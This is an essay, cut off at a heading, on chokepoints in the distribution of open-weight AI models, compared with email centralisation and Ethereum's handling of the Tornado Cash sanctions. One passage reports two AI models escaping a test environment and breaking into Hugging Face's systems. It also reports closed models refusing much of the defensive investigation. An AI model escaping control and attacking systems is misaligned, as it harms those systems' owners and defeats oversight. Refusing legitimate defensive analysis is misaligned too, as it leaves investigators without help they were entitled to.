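# Where control concentrates in open-weight AI, and what leverage that gives for safety

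## What is an open-weight model, and who stands between it and its users?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone may download. The weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further to change its behavior. A fine-tuned model may adopt a company's house style, for example, or stop refusing requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, send their requests to machines that the developer or its partners control. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the file and a large enough computer can do both inference and fine-tuning themselves, and the developer cannot take the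 file back.

Few people download a model's weights themselves. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, reach people mostly through cloud services, as Lee, Li and Widder noted in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), so companies sit between the public weights and most of the public. Something similar happened with email and blockchains, which were designed to work without a centre but came to have large intermediaries. These companies matter for AI safety because they might be able to stop harmful use of a model that nobody can recall, though they might only push that use elsewhere.

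### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models "open-source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI as well. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. For that, the developer has to release three things: the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. (The data themselves may stay private where the developer cannot share them, but a full description may not.)

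An open-weight release can fall short of the definition of open source because it need contain only the weights, or because its licence is too restrictive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared two leading open-weight models of the time, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, and found that both had customised licences. Such a licence may, for example, allow research but restrict commercial use, and a model with that restriction does not meet the definition, however much its developer discloses about the data.

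The missing data matter a good deal to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less to someone who wants to misuse it, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune it. For questions of control, the important distinction is therefore between closed and open-weight models.

### From release to use

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. To investigate, Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Fable, both closed models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It used a version that the chip company Nvidia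 had compressed to run faster, and neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face needed Z.ai's machines.

That chain was short and ended with an expert. A product for the general public can involve many more parties. The table lists them roughly in the order they handle a model, with the underlying cloud and chips at the bottom.

| Who | What it does | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Its own customers' requests, if it also sells access | To publish; after that, very little |
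| Model hub | Stores, lists and distributes model files | Who uploads a file and which accounts download it | To list a file, or to hand it to a given account |
| Makers of the runtime | Write the software that converts, loads and runs the file | The code, and no prompts from users' own machines | Support for a new kind of model |
| Fine-tuning service | Trains the model further on a customer's data | The training data and the resulting model | A job or a customer |
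| Inference host | Runs the model and sells access | Prompts, answers and the paying account | A prompt, a customer or a whole model |
| Router | Passes each request to one of many hosts | Prompts and answers in transit | A request, a customer or a host |
| App | Wraps the model in a product | What its users type, unless the model runs on the device and the app sends nothing back | A request or a user |
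| App store | Distributes the app | The app and its publisher, rarely the conversations | To carry the app |
| Payment company | Moves the money | The merchant and the amounts | To serve the merchant |
| Cloud company | Rents out machines | The customer, and the kind and amount of computing | To rent |
| Chip maker | Sells the processors | Its direct buyers | To sell |

The hub comes early in the path from developer to user. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced Nvidia's agreement to buy the company. A hub can gate a model by requiring an account or approval to download it, and it can withdraw the model altogether. But people keep the copies they have already downloaded, and there are other sources. Meta also distributes Llama through its own website, the hub Kaggle and partners,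 and Solaiman and colleagues list USB sticks among the ways weights can travel.

A published weight file needs a separate program, called a runtime, to run it. The best-studied runtime is llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on ordinary processors. It reads GGUF files, which contain the weights and the information needed to interpret them. A script converts a release from Hugging Face into this format. Usually someone also compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which fits into the memory of a normal laptop.

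Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp and found that the companies that own the models made just 6.7 per cent of the changes concerned with supporting models. The core team and volunteers of unknown affiliation made most of the rest. In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face, so one company now stores the models, looks after the conversion script and employs the people who maintain the runtime. Lee and colleagues think this comes close to an "obligatory passage point", a sociologist's term for a place that everyone has to go through. That is probably too strong for a determined user, since the licence of llama.cpp lets anyone copy the code and carry on without the company. For everyone else, defaults matter a lot. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) looked at applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models without refusals. It found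 that 43 per cent of their descriptions mention Ollama, a program that builds on llama.cpp and fetches a model from its own catalogue with one command, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A mention in a description is weak evidence of heavy use, but it suggests that developers use whatever they can get with one command.

The other route is to let an inference host run the model. Because prompts arrive on the host's machines, the host can monitor requests, limit their rate, and block a user at any time. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured live services and found that the same open-weight model can differ in quality, speed, availability and price from one host to the next. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that, for hosted models in general, the interface is the customer's only evidence of which model answered. A rule that requires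 hosts to serve only a certain safe version of a model would therefore need a way to check that they do.

Routers sit between users and hosts. The router OpenRouter does not store prompts by default, but it keeps data about each request, such as its length, and screens requests for child sexual abuse material. It can keep the requests it flags for review and reporting, and with some hosts, either OpenRouter or the host may keep any request to prevent abuse. Customers can tell OpenRouter to avoid hosts that train on their prompts. So a company can be able to see every request and still keep almost nothing, which matters for any safety measure that depends on noticing a pattern over weeks.

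An app adds its own instructions, stored documents and memory to what the user types, then sends everything to a model. The app's maker often knows who the user is. The model's host may know only the app's account, which could serve a million people, and closing that account cuts them all off. App stores and payment companies have even less precise control, because they can drop a product or a merchant but can't block individual requests.

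All of this runs on machines rented from cloud companies. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), these companies can already tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has used, without reading confidential content. The paper therefore proposes that they keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. These measures would catch a very large training run, but they would not on their own distinguish a chatbot that helps with homework from one that writes fraudulent emails, because both involve running a model and may use the same amount of computing.

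### Concentration, chokepoints and leverage

Market concentration, chokepoints and safety leverage are easy to confuse. A market is concentrated when a few firms have most of it. A chokepoint is an intermediary that handles much of the traffic, is hard to avoid, and can see and stop what passes through it. Safety leverage is the share of harmful use that a measure at a given layer would still prevent after users switch to other routes. A dominant firm is not a chokepoint if its customers can easily leave. Similarly, a host that blocks every harmful request it receives may prevent little harmful use if the people it blocks switch to another host.

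Other fields have ideas similar to the chokepoint. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC Editor, 2023), written for people who design internet protocols, defines centralisation as the condition in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. In law, Kraakman (1986) asked in *Gatekeepers* when people should be held liable for misconduct that they did not commit and do not chiefly profit from, but might have been able to prevent. The examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

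Three tests decide whether a company in the open-model chain is a chokepoint:

1. How much use passes through it?
2. What does it cost to go round it?
3. Can it see what it handles, and act on it?

A company's share of use depends on whether one counts downloads, requests, revenue or users, and each measure can put a different company first. A single download may lead to one experiment or to a service with millions of customers.

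Bypassing an intermediary can take money, skill or time, or mean accepting a worse result, and this varies with the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B at home required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before paying for the servers. Renting such machines is cheaper upfront, but it puts a cloud company back between the model and the user. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, with 8 billion weights, ran on a personal computer. The same host could therefore be a chokepoint for the largest models but not for small ones.

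Controlling how a model is used requires both seeing that use and being able to act on it. A chip maker can refuse a sale but can't see the prompts its chips will process years later. A company that hosts the model can see prompts and act on them, for as long as it chooses to. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI at inference and finds that the commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in production. However, the ratings rest on evidence from major commercial providers, and they hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model. Controls on the platform around it can survive, but a model on someone's own computer has no such platform.

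### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One squares the percentage share of each firm and adds up the results. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is 10,000, its maximum, when one firm has the whole market, and near zero when the market is split among many tiny firms. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. In the example, the largest firm has four times the share of the smallest and contributes sixteen times as much to the index.

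The US merger guidelines of 2023 class a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classes one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the firms with 20 and 10 per cent merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

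These thresholds are conventions that have changed. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Justice Department, confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. The guidelines concern competition, and so mainly prices and choice. A market can therefore pass the test comfortably even if one of its companies could switch off a large part of it.

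The HHI measures concentration in one layer at a time. Suppose twenty inference hosts each have 5 per cent of the market. Their HHI is 20 × 5² = 500, which no competition authority would worry about. But suppose sixteen of them rent their machines from the same cloud company, and the other four from four different ones. By share of usage, the cloud layer has one firm with 80 per cent and four with 5 per cent each, giving an HHI of 6,500. A customer who switches hosts has a good chance of staying on the same cloud company's machines.

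The real chain has layers like this. Ollama and LM Studio, which look like competing ways to run a model at home, both depend on llama.cpp. An industry estimate cited by Lee and colleagues puts Nvidia's share of AI processor revenue at 80 to 90 per cent, which alone contributes 6,400 to 8,100 points to the HHI. Neither llama.cpp nor Nvidia passes all three tests, though, because neither Nvidia nor the makers of llama.cpp can see what people do with the models, and anyone may copy llama.cpp's code.

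Civitai is a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them. OctoML, the company that ran the models one layer below Civitai, could see what users generated and intervene. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML began filtering the pictures it generated for Civitai after reporters found that users were making sexual images, some of which OctoML's own staff had feared might count as child pornography. Civitai added its own restrictions in the same few days. It is unclear how hard it would have been for Civitai to change hosts, but it did not get to choose the filter, and it told its users that it had been notified only a few hours before.

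## Why did email end up with a few large providers?

Email has no central operator. Whoever owns a domain name publishes an entry, called an MX record, in the internet's public directory of names to show which server takes the domain's mail. When someone elsewhere writes to anna@example.org, their server looks up the MX record for example.org, connects to the server listed there and delivers the message. The two servers can have different owners with no contract between them. The owner of example.org can run the server at home, rent one, or point the record at Google, and can switch later without changing anyone's address.

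The protocol for this exchange, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), dates from 1982. Its designers wanted reliable, efficient delivery and did not build in any check on who was sending. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) recounts that many servers passed on mail from anyone by default until the late 1990s. APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023) traces the growth of spam to this openness.

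### How concentrated email is

The most careful count is *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021), which identified who received the mail for 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2017 to 2021, 580,537 random .com domains and 3,496 US government domains. A domain's MX record names the server that receives its mail, but the name can be misleading. The record for gsipartners.com names mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like the company's own server, but the machine at that address is Google's. The study therefore looked first at the security certificate each server presents, then at its greeting message, and used the name in the record only when those failed. In one hand-checked sample of 200 .com domains, the name alone gave the right provider for 79. The combined method was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

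Among the popular domains, Google's share rose from 26.2 to 28.5 per cent over the four years and Microsoft's from 7.9 to 10.8 per cent. The share running their own server fell from 11.7 to 7.9 per cent. Of the domains that gave up their own server, more than a quarter went to Google or Microsoft. Among the random .com domains, the largest provider was GoDaddy, which sells domain names and web hosting, though its share was shrinking. Shares also differed by country. Google and Microsoft handled mail for 65 per cent of the popular Brazilian domains, while Tencent in China and Yandex in Russia had few customers abroad.

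Berezin's newer study, *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, covers the top million domains on 18 July 2026. It puts Google at 21.8 per cent and Microsoft at 16.8, with no other named provider above 1.9. The share of domains with their own server fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Berezin identifies providers by matching server names against about 310 known patterns, so a domain like gsipartners.com would probably count as running its own server, and the true share of self-hosting is likely to be lower than 22.4 per cent. The underlying list of domains also changed in 2022. Both studies nevertheless find that self-hosting is falling.

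Measured by share of domains, the email market falls below the threshold for even moderate concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the usual measure. Google's and Microsoft's shares in 2026 contribute 757 points to the index, and the remaining providers can add at most about 120. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026*, which covers 30 million zones, finds that about three-quarters of domains use neither company, probably because most of those domains belong to small businesses whose mail came with their web hosting.

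But counting domains gives a bakery with two mailboxes the same weight as gmail.com, which belongs to a service with more than 2.5 billion active users, according to tech360.tv. TechRadar's *Most people use Gmail but don't know how full their inbox is* reports a small poll in which 59 per cent of people used Gmail, 19.7 per cent Outlook and 13 per cent Yahoo. Those shares give a concentration index of roughly 4,000. The poll is too small to settle the exact number, but counting people is a better way than counting domains to measure how much mail one company could stop.

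### How spam favoured large providers

Sending a message costs almost nothing, and a server that accepts mail from unknown senders has to estimate which of them are sending spam. Examining every message takes a lot of computing. Hackaday (2022) explains that blocking the network address that spam came from takes less, and that large providers will block a whole range of neighbouring addresses at once. This also blocks mail from legitimate servers in the range.

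A sender's history therefore matters a lot. Yahoo's *FAQs* list the reputations it considers, including those of the sending address, the domain and the entire network. A large provider sends so much wanted mail that a few spammers among its customers presumably do little to harm its reputation. A new server on a rented machine has no history and may be penalised for what others on its network did. Yahoo lets new senders ask for a review, but it guarantees nothing and has no list of approved senders whose mail always gets through. An easy solution is to send through a company that already has a good reputation, which increases that company's share of email.

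Filtering also gets cheaper per mailbox as a provider grows. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*), and one user's spam report can help protect the others. Expertise gets cheaper per mailbox too. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 481 technical documents that define or discuss email standards, and an administrator has to know the important ones whether the server has ten mailboxes or ten million.

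This argument has limits, because some defences need few resources. With greylisting, a server rejects a message at first and accepts it if the sender tries again, which most legitimate servers do and many spammers don't. In the same study, greylisting cut spam by about half without affecting regular delivery. A small operator can therefore keep its own inbox fairly clean, but it has a harder time getting other servers to accept its mail.

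Most people never weigh any of this, because they never choose a mail server. Gmail is free, and a company that subscribes to Google's or Microsoft's office software also gets email. Web hosts bundle email too, but Liu and colleagues found that the hosts' share of .com domains was flat or falling while Google's and Microsoft's grew. Bundling evidently helps, but what the email is bundled with seems to matter too.

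### What standards can and cannot prevent

Mark Nottingham's RFC on centralisation uses email as its main example of federation, in which independent servers connect to one another to provide a single service. He argues that federation makes decentralisation possible but not likely, because the pressures towards a few providers mostly come from outside the protocol. Large operators have lower costs and more data for improving their service. They can also change a feature on their own, while changing a federated system requires persuading many separate operators to change together. When people choose a service mainly because others use it, large providers attract even more users.

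Standards are also voluntary. XMPP, a chat protocol, lets users of different services talk to each other as email does, but many of its largest operators chose not to connect to the others. The large email providers have stayed connected, but they still have power over small ones. If a large provider rejects mail from a small server, the small server loses a big part of its audience and has little recourse, while the large provider is barely affected.

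Nottingham sees little point in refusing to standardise a protocol just because it might lead to centralisation, since almost every existing internet protocol, including the ones that carry the web, allows centralised services on top. Standards can do more by making it easy to switch providers, using encryption to limit what intermediaries see, and providing a ready specification when a law requires services to connect. Email users who own a domain can switch providers easily and keep their address, but someone with a gmail.com address loses it when they leave Gmail.

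### People who run their own servers

Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, describes giving up on running a personal mail server. Fenollosa started with a server at home in 1999, then moved to a rented machine because many other servers refused mail from residential addresses. The rented server used every common authentication measure and had a perfect score on a public testing site. Its IP address had sent only one person's mail for ten years. Large providers still put the messages in spam folders or deleted them without notice, and in September 2022 Fenollosa directed the domain's incoming mail to one of those providers.

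But a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, had run a mail server for about 15 years and could reach Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo without problems. VADOSWARE's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest*, a reply to Fenollosa, encourages readers to keep hosting their own email because the software has never been simpler to run.

It is hard to say whose experience is typical, since people with a grievance and hobbyists both write more than everyone else. The accounts may not conflict, though. Fenollosa blames blacklists that cover whole blocks of addresses. If that is right, a careful administrator can fail because of someone else in the same block, while an equally careful one elsewhere succeeds. In line with this, another Hacker News commenter advises buying a whole block so that nobody else can spoil its reputation, but the smallest block on sale has 256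 addresses, which is a lot for one family's mail. Fenollosa wants providers to stop banning whole blocks and to make bans temporary, starting at ten minutes and growing longer with each offence.

### The bulk-sender rules

In October 2023 Google announced conditions for anyone who sends mail to Gmail users in large quantities, and Yahoo backed the same changes. Microsoft followed in 2025. The conditions rely on three existing standards that make up for SMTP's missing identity check:

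- SPF is a public list of the network addresses that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a digital signature that ties a message to a domain and reveals whether anyone has altered it.
- DMARC is a public policy that tells receivers what to do with a message if neither check confirms the domain in its "From" line. The domain's owner can ask them to reject it, quarantine it, or do nothing.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk senders to have all three, and at least one of the first two must match the visible "From" address. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* gives the same requirements. The companies differ more on volume and complaints. (Yahoo's complaint limit comes from Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, and Microsoft's date and penalties from Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.)

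| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours | A sender of "a significant volume"; no number published | A domain that sends more than 5,000 messages a day |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.3% | No limit; the rule covers authentication |
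| Penalty | Spam folder, or temporary or permanent rejection | Spam folder or rejection | Junk folder, then possible rejection |

Google's upper limit for complaints about a bulk sender is 0.3 per cent of messages, or 300 a day for a company that sends 100,000. A sender above the limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3 per cent for seven days in a row. Google also requires marketing mail to include a one-click way to unsubscribe. A domain that reaches the volume threshold for bulk senders once is classed as one permanently, and mail from its subdomains counts towards the total. Google enforced these rules gently at first and more strictly from November 2025.

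Google reports that its authentication rules had large effects. Gmail had already begun to require some form of authentication in 2022, and Kumaran wrote that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75 per cent. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's results for the bulk-sender rules in October 2024: 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer that year. If the 65 per cent and the 265 billion cover the same period, senders still sent Gmail users about 143 billion unauthenticated messages.

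These are Google's own numbers, and they count unauthenticated mail rather than fraud or spam, since a fraudster who buys a domain can authenticate it. But outside evidence also suggests that senders responded. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024, and Berezin finds a visible jump in the number of DMARC records when the rules came in.

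Senders mostly did the minimum. The rules accept a DMARC policy of "do nothing", and in July 2026 only 46.9 per cent of the 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record had a policy of full enforcement. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, set a "do nothing" policy and gave no other instructions. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* says Microsoft did not demand more because of the risk of disrupting legitimate mail, and that it would move towards stricter rules over time.

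The authentication standards were available before 2024, but many bulk senders ignored them until doing so meant losing access to customers. A shop that dislikes Google's rules can move its own mail to another provider, but its customers keep their Gmail addresses, and mail can reach those inboxes only through Google. The sender's ability to switch therefore matters little, because the recipient chose Gmail. Google can also see who is sending and refuse delivery, so it passes all three tests of a chokepoint for mail to its own users. For a legitimate business, complying is a small burden compared with losing access to those customers. It is much less clear whether anyone has similar control over model files, which need no recipient.

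A spammer who wants to send a million messages a day could stay under the volume threshold by spreading them over 250 domains at 4,000 each, although ordinary spam filters would still apply. The rules also don't cover business mailboxes at Google or Microsoft. Microsoft's reason is that companies route their mail in complicated ways that can break DMARC.

Forwarding can break email authentication. A forwarded message arrives from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list, and if the forwarder has changed the text, the signature fails as well. Google doesn't require forwarded mail to match the "From" address if the forwarder adds headers recording the earlier checks. A commenter on Microsoft's announcement complained that the new rules were stopping forwarded mail from trusted companies to Hotmail and Outlook customers. The commenter said the companies had been complaining to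 their mail providers for more than a week, and the providers were struggling to reach the right people at Microsoft.

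## What happened when governments put pressure on blockchain intermediaries?

Google can set terms for bulk email because a message to a Gmail address has to go through Google. The designers of blockchains wanted to prevent that kind of power. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Thousands of computers keep identical copies, and new transactions join it in batches called blocks. Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs small programs called smart contracts, can add a block every 12 seconds. Anyone can submit a transaction, and in principle no company can keep it out. The US government tested this in August 2022 by sanctioning Tornado Cash, a service made up of Ethereum programs that nobody could switch off.

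### How a transaction reaches a block

A user's wallet app first sends the transaction to the network. Users who don't run one of the network's computers send it through an access service such as Infura. The transaction then normally waits in the mempool, a pool that anyone can read.

The protocol picks a validator at random to propose each block. Validators are people or companies that have locked up 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as a guarantee of good behaviour. Many owners of ether lock it up through a staking pool or an exchange, so a few organisations propose a large share of the blocks.

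Proposers used to choose the contents of their own blocks. But the order of transactions can be worth money. For example, someone who sees a large purchase waiting in the mempool can buy first and sell once the price has risen. Specialised companies called builders are better at finding profitable orderings, and since late 2022 most validators have taken finished blocks from them. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The builder sends its block to a relay, a go-between that both sides trust. The relay shows the proposer a short header and the price the builder will pay, but not the transactions. The relay releases the block only after the proposer has signed the header with the best offer.

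This system accounted for about 20 per cent of blocks when it started on 15 September 2022 and more than 85 per cent by 3 November. Validators had a financial reason to join, because proposers who used builders generally earned more per block at the 25th percentile than those who didn't earned at the 75th.

The table compares the largest builders and relays in the system's first two months with a recent snapshot from the tracking site MEV Watch. The early figures are calculated from the block counts in *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023).

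| | September to November 2022 | Recent snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Flashbots 38%, Builder0x69 20%, bloXroute 18% (HHI about 2,300) | Titan 53%, Quasar 21%, BuilderNet 11% (HHI about 3,500) |
| Relays | Flashbots 79%, bloXroute's largest relay 9%, Eden 3% (HHI about 6,400) | Ultra Sound 33%, Titan 31%, Aestus 19% (HHI about 2,600) |

By this index, relays have become less concentrated and builders more concentrated, and both are still well above the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration. Among validators, the staking pool Lido proposed 27 per cent of all blocks in the 2022 period, and the exchange Coinbase 14 per cent. Access services are harder to measure, because the blockchain doesn't record which service forwarded a transaction.

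### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Ethereum transactions are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can follow their payments. Tornado Cash lets users move money to a new address without a visible link to the old one. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user gives the program a mathematical proof that they know the code for one of the deposits still in the pool, without revealing which one, and the program pays 1 ether to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposits in the pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money came out. In 2020, the developers gave up their ability to change the programs.

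On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treats the sanctions as a "quasi-natural experiment". The price of Tornado Cash's token was rising until the day before, so the news seems to have been a surprise. Many kinds of intermediary then had to decide separately what to do about the same transactions. OFAC had given them little guidance, and lawyers disagreed about whether a builder, relay or validator had to leave the transactions out.

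### How many blocks left the transactions out

Four relays announced that they would comply: Flashbots, Blocknative, Eden and one of bloXroute's three. Wahrstätter and colleagues searched all 443,831 blocks from the start of the new system to 15 November 2022 for deposits to Tornado Cash and withdrawals from it. Flashbots' relay had delivered 203,971 of these blocks, and none contained either. They concluded from this that companies filtering for sanctions had made at least 46 per cent of Ethereum's blocks.

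Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend* gives the better-known figure of 79 per cent, the record on MEV Watch. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) puts the level in November 2022 at 80 per cent. The 46 per cent average is compatible with the 79 per cent peak because it includes the early weeks, when many validators didn't use relays yet.

MEV Watch counts the blocks that came through relays with a compliance policy, whether or not those blocks left out a waiting transaction. It can therefore understate filtering, because a neutral relay may deliver a block that its builder has already filtered, or overstate it, because compliant relays sometimes missed sanctioned transactions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: MEV Countermeasures*, found that none of the compliant relays updated its filter promptly when OFAC extended its list on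 8 November 2022. The filters still mostly worked. Heimbach and colleagues, who collected data from all eleven known relays up to March 2023, found sanctioned transactions in 0.21 per cent of Flashbots' blocks, compared with more than 14 per cent for the neutral relay Manifold.

Heimbach and colleagues found that sanctioned transactions were about twice as likely to appear in Ethereum blocks that validators had put together themselves as in blocks supplied by builders and relays. Ethereum's developers had hoped that using builders and relays would prevent censorship, since there is little point in pressuring a validator over a block it can't read. But hiding the contents from validators left builders and relays to decide which transactions to include, and there were far fewer of them to pressure.

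The share of compliant blocks then fell quickly. It dropped below half in February 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Fewer Than Half of New Ethereum Blocks Over the Past 24 Hours* (2023), and reached 27 per cent in May. The sanctions were still in force, but validators could switch to new relays that had no filters. Flashbots had made it easier to start a rival relay by publishing the code for its own. An Ethereum educator quoted in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum OPAC compliant blocks in decline after touching 80%* (2022) also credited a setting that lets validators build their own block when outside offers are low.

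Filtering also puts a relay at a commercial disadvantage, because it must turn away some blocks, including some of the highest-paying ones, and validators generally take the highest offer. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, an analysis on Flashbots' own forum, lists not having this disadvantage among the strengths of Ultra Sound, a neutral relay that had become the largest. Flashbots' relay now has about 1 per cent of the market.

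### Why partial compliance delays and does not block

Suppose a share *c* of blocks leaves out a certain kind of transaction, and each block is an independent draw. The chance that such a transaction misses *k* blocks in a row is *c*^*k*. Its chance of getting into any one block is 1 − *c*, so it waits 1/(1 − *c*) blocks on average, or 12/(1 − *c*) seconds at 12 seconds per block.

| Share of blocks that exclude it | Expected wait | Chance of still waiting after 10 blocks (2 minutes) |
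|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds | 0% |
| 46% | 22 seconds | 0.04% |
| 79% | 57 seconds | 9.5% |
| 89% | 109 seconds | 31% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 90% |
| 100% | for ever | 100% |

When compliance peaked at 79 per cent, a Tornado Cash user could expect to wait about a minute. The wait becomes long only when compliance is nearly complete. Raising compliance from 0 to 79 per cent adds 45 seconds to the expected wait, while raising it from 79 to 99 per cent adds 19 minutes.

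The measured delays roughly fit. Wahrstätter and colleagues ran a computer on the network that noted when it first saw each of 316.5 million transactions, and compared this with the time of the block that included them. To make the comparison fair, they matched Tornado Cash transactions with others from the same blocks that paid similar fees. In November 2022 the Tornado Cash transactions took 29.3 seconds on average and the others 8.7. In the formula, a wait of 29.3 seconds corresponds to an exclusion rate of 59 per cent, which lies between the two-month average and the peak. (The formula slightly overstates waits, because most transactions arrive partway through a 12-second interval.)

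A half-minute delay hardly matters to Tornado Cash users, who face no deadlines, but it can still harm traders because prices may move in the meantime. Blockworks wrote that Ethereum stays free of censorship as long as less than about 99 per cent of blocks are filtered. That threshold seems too high, since the resulting 20-minute wait would ruin many trades.

The formula also assumes that validators who leave a transaction out still accept blocks that include it. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that if more than half of the validators leave a transaction out and also refuse to build on blocks that include it, no blockchain of Ethereum's type can guarantee that the transaction ever gets in. Nobody seems to have tried this with Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found no effort by the people running the network's computers to reject blocks that contained them.

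On 17 August 2023 a federal court held that OFAC could sanction smart contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, although several had included them regularly before. Some had evidently waited to exclude them because the law was unclear. But the transactions could still go into the other 11 per cent of blocks, with an expected wait of under two minutes, and they kept going through. Brownworth and colleagues estimate that the share of all blocks containing them fell by only 0.18 percentage points, a change barely distinguishable from chance. Without the builders Titan and Faith, the fall was 0.79 points.

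Titan, which then built about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, included nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders still handled. Brownworth and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign of fragility. If Titan had stopped too and only 1 per cent of blocks had remained open to them, the wait would have risen to 20 minutes. The builders that kept including these transactions don't seem to have done it for money, because blocks containing them earned 15 to 23 per cent less in the fees that users add to get priority. Brownworth and colleagues think these builders acted out of conviction.

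Titan now builds more than half of all blocks, but if it alone began to filter transactions, the expected wait for a filtered transaction would be only about 26 seconds. Titan is therefore not a chokepoint unless other builders filter too. The same calculation applies to companies that host AI models, if a user refused by one host can easily try another.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the 2023 ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, holding that unchangeable smart contracts are not property and so the sanctions law did not allow OFAC to block them. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list on 21 March 2025. Government-driven censorship on Ethereum has since become too rare to study statistically, according to *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026). The paper also forecasts that an upgrade called Glamsterdam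 will make relays unnecessary, though builders would still decide what goes into blocks. The upgrade was still in testing in October 2026, according to *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Test Puts Builder Trust Under Pressure* (Brooks, 2026).

### The companies that could refuse outright

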